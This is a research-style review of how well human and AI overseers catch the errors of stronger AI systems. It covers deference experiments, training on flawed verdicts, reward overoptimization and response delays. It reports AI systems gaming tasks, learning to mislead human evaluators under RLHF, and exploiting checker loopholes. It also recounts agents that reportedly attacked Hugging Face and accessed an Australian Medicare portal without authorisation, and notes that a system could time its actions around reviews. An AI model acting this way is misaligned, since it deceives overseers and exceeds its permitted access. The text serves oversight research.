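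More recent and more encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), in which weak monitors overseeing a stronger agent detected more when they had more computing time. Extra time helped more when the monitors could read the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Extra computing time can therefore make up for some lack of capability, particularly if the overseer has informative material to examine.

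### Sandwiching

An overseer's detection rate is hard to measure when nobody can tell which answers are wrong. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end. If an oversight method repeatedly passes this test, there is some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can check.

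Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, using the exam questions and the timed reading task described earlier. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tested | 66% | 67% |
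| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Even with the model's help, participants performed well below the experts. Their notes describe sensible ways of questioning an unreliable assistant. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the reading task, they asked for quotations they could check against the story.

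The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes. The four participants' combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions. It was wrong on 19% of those, which accounts for about 16 of the 22 errors. A supervisor who double-checked only the less confident answers would have missed most of the errors.

The test was also easier than real oversight in that participants saw the correct answer after every question and could find out which of their strategies worked. Someone overseeing a system on questions that nobody can answer gets no such feedback. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the task, so the feedback may not have helped much. Bowman and colleagues still consider the feedback a serious departure from the original design, because deciding when a method is reliable enough to use is a large part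 of the problem.

### Checking the answer or deferring to the model

A person can improve on a model's answers without being able to tell when the model is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and suggested that participants may often have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

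A person who knows the answers to 43% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest would score about 57%, which is what participants scored on the exam questions without help. If that person follows this rule and accepts the model's answer to every question they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those, their score would rise to about 75.5%. Participants averaged 75.4% with the model's help.

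The close match is partly luck, since questions that are easy for people are often easy for models too. But it shows that participants could have made the whole gain on the exam questions without any of them spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. On the timed reading task, the same calculation gives 72%, but the actual score was 77%, so participants probably did more than the calculation assumes.

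Recchia and colleagues found a similar difference between the tasks in how conversation length related to accuracy. On the reading task, the number of messages made no difference. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model, longer conversations might have gone with better answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may ask more about harder questions.

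The rule depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, so it stops working as models improve. Suppose a later model answers 95% of the questions correctly, including every question that the person can answer. The person has nothing to correct, and all of the model's errors fall on questions where the person defers. The pair will score 95%, but the model would score the same without the person, so the high score isn't evidence of good oversight.

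In the debate game studied by Engels and colleagues, more capable judges won more often. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers. To rule this out, researchers would have to give more capable judges harder questions. A judge who can solve a problem also can't necessarily check someone else's solution. Recchia and colleagues cite work in which language models often failed to refute subtly incorrect programs for problems they could solve themselves.

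### Two experiments on deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions about medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were unlikely to know the answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right exactly 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a GPT-3.5 model. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by agreeing with the model on everything.

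Participants gave the correct answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of about 18%. On the scale used earlier, their separation of right answers from wrong ones was about 0.6, compared with 3.6 for the overseer in the 10,000-action example. The detection rate overstates how well they detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model changed its mind and supported the right answer during the conversation. People reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together the model's replies in only 40 cases.

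Half the participants also saw arguments the model wrote for both answers. This had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. That comparison wasn't in the original analysis plan, so it needs repeating, but the result is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' finding that an opposing argument mainly helps when the first one is wrong.

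In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with much more time and better resources. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of suggested questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written too. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Weak suggestions may partly explain why the list didn't improve accuracy, since experts judged that only about 40% of them were likely to help.

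Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened in both groups, and it still happened when participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a wrong answer about contract law might state four rules correctly and misapply a fifth. Someone who looks up the first four will find them all true, and may become more convinced of the wrong conclusion.

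Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Seeing the AI's answers, which were usually right, therefore brought no visible benefit. The comparison can't show that seeing them did harm, because the group of ten was too small and was not randomly assigned.

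The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* warns that these results apply only to the simple methods and settings tested, and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They still suggest that an oversight method should at least do better than always agreeing with the model, and that it should do so by catching the model's errors.

### Hidden defects in working code

The 2026 experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows where detection fails in realistic work. Each of the 36 participants supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that obviously failed the supplied checks in two, and code that passed the checks but had a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

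The researchers traced what people did in the 71 tasks with silent defects:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

People found and fixed two more defects by other routes, so they noticed 32 of the 71, or 45%. The largest drop was between cases where people checked anything at all and cases where they checked something that could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its code would reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five other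 cases, people produced evidence of the defect but failed to see what it meant.

An employer who counted how often reviewers ran extra tests would therefore conclude that oversight was working well. The reviewers' own confidence would be little help either, because it averaged only slightly higher for defects they fixed than for those they didn't (4.30 against 4.12 out of 5 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

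Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect if detection depends on the capability gap. The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident.

People also improved during the session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the second three, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. They checked about as often, but their checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. This looks more like an improved ability to separate good work from bad than a lower threshold for flagging defects. But practice may explain some of the improvement, and an overseer of a highly capable system may never find out which defects it missed.

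Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came directly after one with an obvious failure, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, people overseeing a very reliable system would be less alert when a rare mistake occurred, because it would usually follow a long run of good work.

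### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

Two equally accurate overseers can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Its overseer answers the same questions, also gets 20 wrong, and flags every answer that differs from its own.

If the overseer's errors are independent of the system's, it will miss about 4 of the system's 20 errors, catch the other 16, and wrongly flag 16 of the system's 80 correct answers. If instead the overseer gets exactly the same 20 questions wrong, it will flag nothing, and all 20 errors will get through. The more the two sets of errors overlap, the more accurate the system appears.

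Shared errors also remove the benefit of adding a second overseer. In the 10,000-action example, one harmful action gets past the first overseer each day. A second overseer with the same 90% detection rate and independent errors would reduce that to one every ten days. If it missed the same actions as the first, one would still get through every day, and oversight would cost twice as much.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) proposed a way to measure how far two language models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, a stronger AI overseer could be more accurate than the weak one it replaces and still miss many of the errors that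 matter, and training models on its judgments could reinforce those errors.

Kenton and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same favouritism. Both their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 less persuasive than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers speculated that judges prefer arguments from their own model family.

In the chess experiment, a judge built from the same model as the players missed 61% of the imposters. Le Mercier and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on labelled examples to detect imposters. When it could expel the players it suspected, the group went from a median deficit of about 284 centipawns to an advantage of 262, even though the detector had never seen those imposters' strategies. A specialised overseer can therefore be useful even if it is far less capable overall. But the small model differed from the judge in both training and origin, so we can't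 tell from this result how many of the judge's misses came from errors it shared with the players.

A human overseer who reads a system's answer before forming a view can adopt its errors. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants recorded their own view before they saw or heard anything from the model, a common safeguard against this. They still moved towards the model's answer, including when it was wrong. Most started out close to guessing, so they had little independent judgement to preserve.

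## Training a system on a weak overseer's verdicts

The experiments above tested overseers on work that didn't change in response to their verdicts. When the verdicts also train the system, wrongly approved behaviour becomes more common, so an overseer can become much less accurate without judging anything differently.

### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose 0.1% of a system's outputs have a certain flaw. The overseer approves 90% of the flawed outputs, perhaps because they sound more confident, and 80% of the good ones. If the system receives a reward of 1 for each approval, flawed outputs receive 0.1 more reward on average than good ones.

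Exponential reweighting is a simple model of what training does with this difference. Each update multiplies the share of every behaviour by e^(ηr), where r is its average reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If p(n) is the flawed share after n updates and a is its reward advantage, then

p(n) / (1 − p(n)) = e^(ηan) × p(0) / (1 − p(0))

With a step size of 1, the odds grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, over 100 updates.

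| Updates | Share of outputs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 75 | 64% |
| 100 | 96% |

Now suppose that before training, another 10% of outputs contain ordinary mistakes, and the overseer rejects 90% of those. It therefore catches 89% of all bad outputs at the start. The ordinary mistakes earn so little reward that training soon eliminates them. After 100 updates, almost every bad output has the flaw, and the overseer, applying the same standards as before, catches only 10% of them.

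The calculation assumes that the reward advantage stays at 0.1, that the overseer never adapts, that the system produces only these kinds of output, and that nothing holds it close to its original behaviour. It also uses average rewards, whereas real training uses sampled outputs, and a batch of 256 would contain no example of the flaw about 77% of the time.

Real training may also amplify rare behaviour more slowly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe training with equations from the study of natural selection. Their equation for one common training method has an extra factor that slows the growth of rare behaviours. With the same advantage and step size, the flaw would take roughly 10,000 updates to reach half of all outputs, compared with 69 in the simpler model. In both models, a flaw that never appears at the start can't grow.

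### Random and systematic errors

The overseer's error in this example is systematic because it depends on a feature of the output that the system can learn to produce. A random error depends only on whether the output is good or bad, so the system can't learn to cause it.

Random errors tend to average out. If D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, good outputs receive an average reward of 1 − F and bad ones 1 − D, which gives good outputs an advantage of D − F. In Rad and colleagues' model, training improves the system when D is greater than F and makes it worse when D is less than F. As long as D is greater than F, random errors affect only how long the improvement takes. Their experiments on programming tasks, with artificial errors added to the verdicts, showed the same threshold.

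By this standard, even a poor overseer could train a system well if the overseer's errors were random. For the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, D − F was about 0.2, which would be enough under that condition. However, confirmation bias of the kind seen in the second experiment causes systematic errors.

Random errors can also do harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verdicts in training. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can lower final accuracy if the amount of training is fixed.

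Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly, using arithmetic problems that a computer can check perfectly. They added chosen errors to the computer's verdicts and trained two small models on the results. With correct verdicts, both models improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. Random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers that had a certain feature also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid the feature. When the checker rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

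Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, it was soon accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. By about the 50th update, nearly every output earned full reward, leaving the models little to learn from. When the checker accepted anything containing a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. Accuracy levelled off too early with a word that tended to appear in ordinary working, and fell almost to zero with one that tended to appear in answers with invented results.

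The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results. For the word-based errors, the outcome depended most on how often the model already showed the wrongly rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour usually went with correct answers.

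*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with AI judges. One judge accepted any answer in the wrong format. A model that the researchers had primed to give such answers began exploiting this error after about 300 of them had earned rewards. Without the priming, the model gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 outputs and never exploited the error. A measure of how exposed each error was, taken before training, was a much better predictor of which errors models would exploit than the judge's accuracy.

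Some systematic errors don't get worse with training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study errors that were already in a set of programming tests in use, whereas Egashira and colleagues planted theirs. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and that the inflation didn't grow over 800 updates.

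### Students that outperform their teachers

A system can sometimes learn more from a weak overseer than the overseer knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

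gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

In one test, a weak teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly. A stronger model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on the weak teacher's labels. Training on the weak teacher's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels.

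On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. Students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing on chess puzzles and only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The last result matters most for oversight because developers use such predictions as the reward in training.

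A wider capability gap also had mixed effects. For a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered on image classification fell steadily as the gap widened.

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of error. Students did far better than their labels when the errors were random, but improved little on the teacher when the errors were easy to reproduce. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's verdict into every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and encouraging students to be confident raised it only to about 5%. The hopeful results therefore depend on the student not imitating its teacher's mistakes. Larger students in the main experiments imitated fewer of them,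 but Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman systems may be very good at imitating people.

Later research has confirmed that students can outperform weak teachers and has clarified the limits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that existing theories usually attribute the student's success to an advantage over the teacher, such as greater capacity or stopping before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that success requires an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and a student that isn't trained for too long. Burns and colleagues had already seen accuracy rise and then fall during training when the student was much more capable than the teacher. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language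 tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident errors can do much more damage on unfamiliar kinds of examples.

The largest recent gain is in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two people spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. AI agents then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%. Anthropic says in a technical post on the work that the agents also gamed the task in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production. A more basic difficulty is that measuring the share of the gap recovered requires correct labels, so agents that search for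 methods by improving this score depend on information that the overseer of a superhuman system would lack.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

People's verdicts are expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict them and use its scores as the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes harder for a high score. A large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then trained a language model to score well with the smaller ones. The true reward rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system tries things and learns from rewards, it followed the formula

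R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance between the trained system and the original, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much their output distributions differ. The constant α reflects the benefit of pursuing the reward, and β reflects how fast that benefit diminishes. True reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, true reward would peak at a distance of about 20 and return to its starting value at about 55.

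Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding extra length after the extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, then under ordinary assumptions about that noise, optimising it still raises the true reward, though by less than the score suggests.

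Better overseers helped, as larger reward models had a smaller β and more training data also gave better results. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with fresh verdicts and a new reward model, would add βd log k to the true reward if α and β stayed the same and the distances from each round added up. True reward peaked at almost the same distance whether the language model being trained had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however, and Gao and colleagues caution that more capable systems might manipulate the reward model.

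*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect.

### When people approve more wrong answers

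An experiment that uses a model in place of human judges can't show whether training also misleads people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

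After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The detection rates below come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change in them.

| Task and reward | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
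|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the second row, people ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If right and wrong answers were equally common, their detection rate would have been lower than their false-alarm rate. In Rad and colleagues' model, further training on such verdicts makes a system worse.

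Carelessness doesn't explain the decline, since people spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's and ran slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The trained models could also be hard to monitor in other ways. Their incorrect programs were less readable. A detector that examines a model's internal activity recognised deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on the trained model's errors. This shows that success on planted misbehaviour may not carry over to errors that arise by themselves, though it doesn't prove that training hid anything from the detector.

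The models were small and are now several generations old, and the evaluators had limited time. The reward for programming came from simple tests chosen to resemble the ones people wrote, so people's verdicts didn't train that model directly. Similar effects have since appeared with newer models and AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

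### Where the two sets of results conflict

The hopeful and worrying results mostly concern different situations. In weak-to-strong experiments, the teacher labels a fixed set of examples that the student has no influence over. In reinforcement learning, the system produces the work that the overseer judges, so if it happens upon an error that the overseer rewards, that error becomes more common. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models but didn't train systems with them. A developer could build a reward model that is more accurate than its human labellers and still damage a system by optimising that model's score too far.

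In both sets of results, mistakes that the system could learn did much more lasting harm than random mistakes, which did little.

Studies disagree about what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, while Gao and colleagues found that size had little effect. Gupta and Joshi cite results that suggest greater capability makes the problem worse. A system too weak to produce a wrongly rewarded behaviour can't exploit the mistaken reward, while longer training and more reasoning make shortcuts more common. In one study outside reinforcement learning, an AI checker's detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it checked became stronger.

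One possible explanation is that capability helps a system avoid copying errors in fixed labels, but also helps it find errors in verdicts it can influence. If so, weak-to-strong results are a poor guide to reinforcement learning. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same overseer's verdicts, both as fixed labels and through reinforcement learning. The existing evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

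### Measuring again after training

An overseer's detection rate measured before training applies to work that the system may no longer produce afterwards. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a true reward alongside the training reward.

The correct labels must come from a source other than the overseer. A developer who relied on the approval rates in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved. A stronger AI judge may not be independent enough either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of small judges and scored the results with a much larger one. When the small judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the larger judge's scores rose too, but according to Gupta and Joshi, the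 models' outputs had fooled the larger judge as well. Answer keys, thorough tests and experts with plenty of time are safer sources where they exist.

The number of labels needed depends on how common bad outputs are. Reliably detecting a fall from 59% to 35%, as in the second row of the table, takes about 70 bad outputs before training and another 70 afterwards. If only 1% of outputs are bad, finding 70 of them in a random sample means labelling about 7,000 outputs each time. Checking only the outputs that the overseer flagged would require fewer labels, but it would miss every bad output that the overseer approved.

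Using correct labels in training doesn't remove the need to measure again how many wrong answers a flawed checker catches. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker for one update in ten was enough to help models that would otherwise have levelled off too early, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second update. In most cases, the models learned to do the arithmetic properly, but the flawed checker still ended up accepting all their remaining wrong answers.

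## What happens before the overseer responds

An overseer who judges every case correctly can still respond too late to prevent harm. Delay, Δ, has three parts: the time to notice that something is wrong, the time to decide what to do, and the time to do it. Speeding up one part may barely reduce the total. In the earlier hospital example, noticing the missed bleed twice as fast would cut Δ only from 61 minutes to 60.5.

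### Which parts grow

Long tasks mostly increase the time it takes to notice a mistake, because it may have no visible effect until much later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median run went wrong 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a ten-hour run that followed this pattern, the mistake would come after 1.8 hours, and an overseer who waited for a visible failure would not notice it until 8.5 hours into the run.

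In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, and no response removed the error. That last result makes recovery look rarer than it is, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which would mostly leave out cases where an agent caught its mistake and recovered. The annotations also came from a language model, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 of its 96 records.

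When many agents work in parallel, deciding and acting take longer too. The overseer has to work out which agent caused a problem and whether two alarms belong to the same incident, then stop every agent involved. After an attack by AI agents, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed out that such agents give defenders more evidence to interpret (Fortune, 2026). Alarms also wait in a queue if reviewers are overloaded. Work that is hard to read slows both noticing and deciding, because the overseer needs more evidence to become suspicious and more time to confirm the suspicion.

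The timing of reviews can add further delay. OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents and passes suspicious cases to people. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent did something harmful ten minutes into a four-hour interaction, the monitor might not review that action until 4 hours and 20 minutes later, and people would still have to investigate.

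### Two measured delays from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's dates, as reported by Fortune, the attack began on 9 July, ended on 13 July and was publicly disclosed on 16 July. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, dates the attack to 11 July and says Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. If both accounts are right, Hugging Face took about two days to notice the attack and two more to stop it.

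OpenAI took longer to discover that its own agents were responsible. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 20 July as the day OpenAI realised that the breach at Hugging Face was part of an incident it was already investigating. That was 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The delay is longer if measured from the behaviour that led to the attack, which OpenAI says had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop (2026). Someone reporting a delay therefore has to state whose response they are timing, and from which event.

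In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date as 18 June, following the Australian prime minister. It was already the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out what followed, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

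| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record until it emailed the agency | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency saw it | 10 to 11 September | About 35 hours |
| Until the agency began checking the claim | 11 to 14 September | 3 days |

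The prime minister's office heard about the access nine days after the email. If OpenAI had noticed the access within an hour but the later stages had taken just as long, the agency would still have waited at least another 29 days to hear about it. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice, since it found the access while reviewing earlier work after the Hugging Face incident. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its apology that it should have handled its response better.

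These delays are much longer than the monitor's 30 minutes, but the monitor covers coding agents that OpenAI's staff use, whereas the Medicare access happened during training and evaluation. The review that found it covered billions of runs. A laboratory can have a fast monitor in one part of its operations and take months to notice something in another.

### The race between harm and response

Suppose that a harmful action takes an average of T to do its damage and that the overseer's response takes an average of Δ. The simplest model treats both times as exponential, which means that the damage is equally likely to occur in any given minute, however long it has already been on its way, and so is the response. The damage then occurs at a rate of 1/T and the response at a rate of 1/Δ. The chance that the response comes first is its share of the two rates combined:

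share stopped in time = (1/Δ) / (1/T + 1/Δ) = T / (T + Δ)

When the two averages are equal, the overseer stops half of the harm. If the system becomes twice as fast and the overseer's average delay stays the same, the share falls to a third. Stopping 90% of the harm requires an average delay of T/9, and stopping 99% requires T/99.

The formula covers only cases that the overseer eventually detects. An overseer that detects 90% of cases with a delay equal to T would prevent 45% of the harm. Perfect detection would raise this only to 50%, while halving the delay would raise it to 60%.

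The exponential model flatters slow overseers because some of their responses happen to be very quick. The results are worse if every response takes exactly the same time:

| Average delay | Share stopped if delays vary exponentially | Share stopped if every delay is the same |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of T | 91% | 90% |
| Half of T | 67% | 61% |
| Equal to T | 50% | 37% |
| Twice T | 33% | 14% |
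| Ten times T | 9% | Less than 0.01% |

The choice of delay model determines whether a slow overseer stops some of the harm or practically none, though it hardly matters for a fast one. Researchers therefore need to measure the whole spread of delays as well as the average. Both columns also assume that the time to harm and the time to respond are unrelated. This assumption would fail if a system could predict when reviews happen, because it might then act just after one.

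### When removal comes too late to matter

The best data on what slow responses achieve come from social media platforms, although these oversee people's posts rather than the actions of an AI system. For *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected over 500,000 records of illegal content that five platforms had removed in 2024. Delays ranged from several days to weeks, and in some cases up to a year.

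They then simulated how posts spread among about 10,000 accounts whose follower links came from Twitter data. Accounts posted and reshared messages, favoring appealing, recent and popular ones. At each step, every illegal post had a fixed chance of removal, which the researchers set to match a chosen average delay. A removed post disappeared from everyone's feed.

Removing illegal content within hours greatly reduced how much of it circulated and how many people saw it. The benefit shrank quickly as the delay grew and became negligible beyond a couple of weeks, a delay that Truong and colleagues report is typical of most platforms.

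The exponential formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a post does its damage in one day on average. Removing posts after an average delay of six hours would prevent 80% of the damage, but an average delay of 14 days would prevent only about 7%. A platform that slow could remove every illegal post and still have little effect on what people see.

The two-week figure depends on how fast posts spread in the simulation, so it doesn't carry over to AI agents, which may do damage in minutes. Truong and colleagues also had to assume that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If illegal posts spread faster, the deadline would be shorter. They caution against simply demanding faster removal, because moderators who hurry may take down more legal content by mistake.

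### Why it takes time to be sure

Overseers could notice trouble sooner by raising an alarm at the first odd sign, but they would raise more false alarms. Statisticians study this trade-off in a field called quickest change detection. They assume that a system behaves normally until some unknown moment and badly from then on, and that each observation provides a little evidence of the change.

A standard method for detecting a change in a system is the cumulative-sum procedure, which dates from the 1950s. The overseer keeps a score that starts at zero. After each observation, the overseer works out how many times more likely that observation would be if the system had changed than if it had not, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. If the score falls below zero, the overseer resets it to zero. The overseer raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

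While the system behaves normally, the score tends to stay near zero. After the change, it climbs by an average of I per observation, where I is the information each observation carries. The unit is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms. Setting the threshold at ln(γ) keeps false alarms at least γ observations apart on average, so

expected delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers, use a version of this formula in their preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) and trace it to work by Gary Lorden in 1971. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations and 0.1 nats per observation, the delay is about 92 observations. If a more capable system hides its behaviour better, so that each observation carries only 0.05 nats, the delay doubles to about 184.

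An overseer who accepted ten times as many false alarms would cut the delay only from 92 observations to 69. Better information helps much more. In the bell-curve model used earlier for suspicion scores, I equals d²/2, where d is the separation between good and bad behaviour, so doubling the separation cuts the delay to a quarter.

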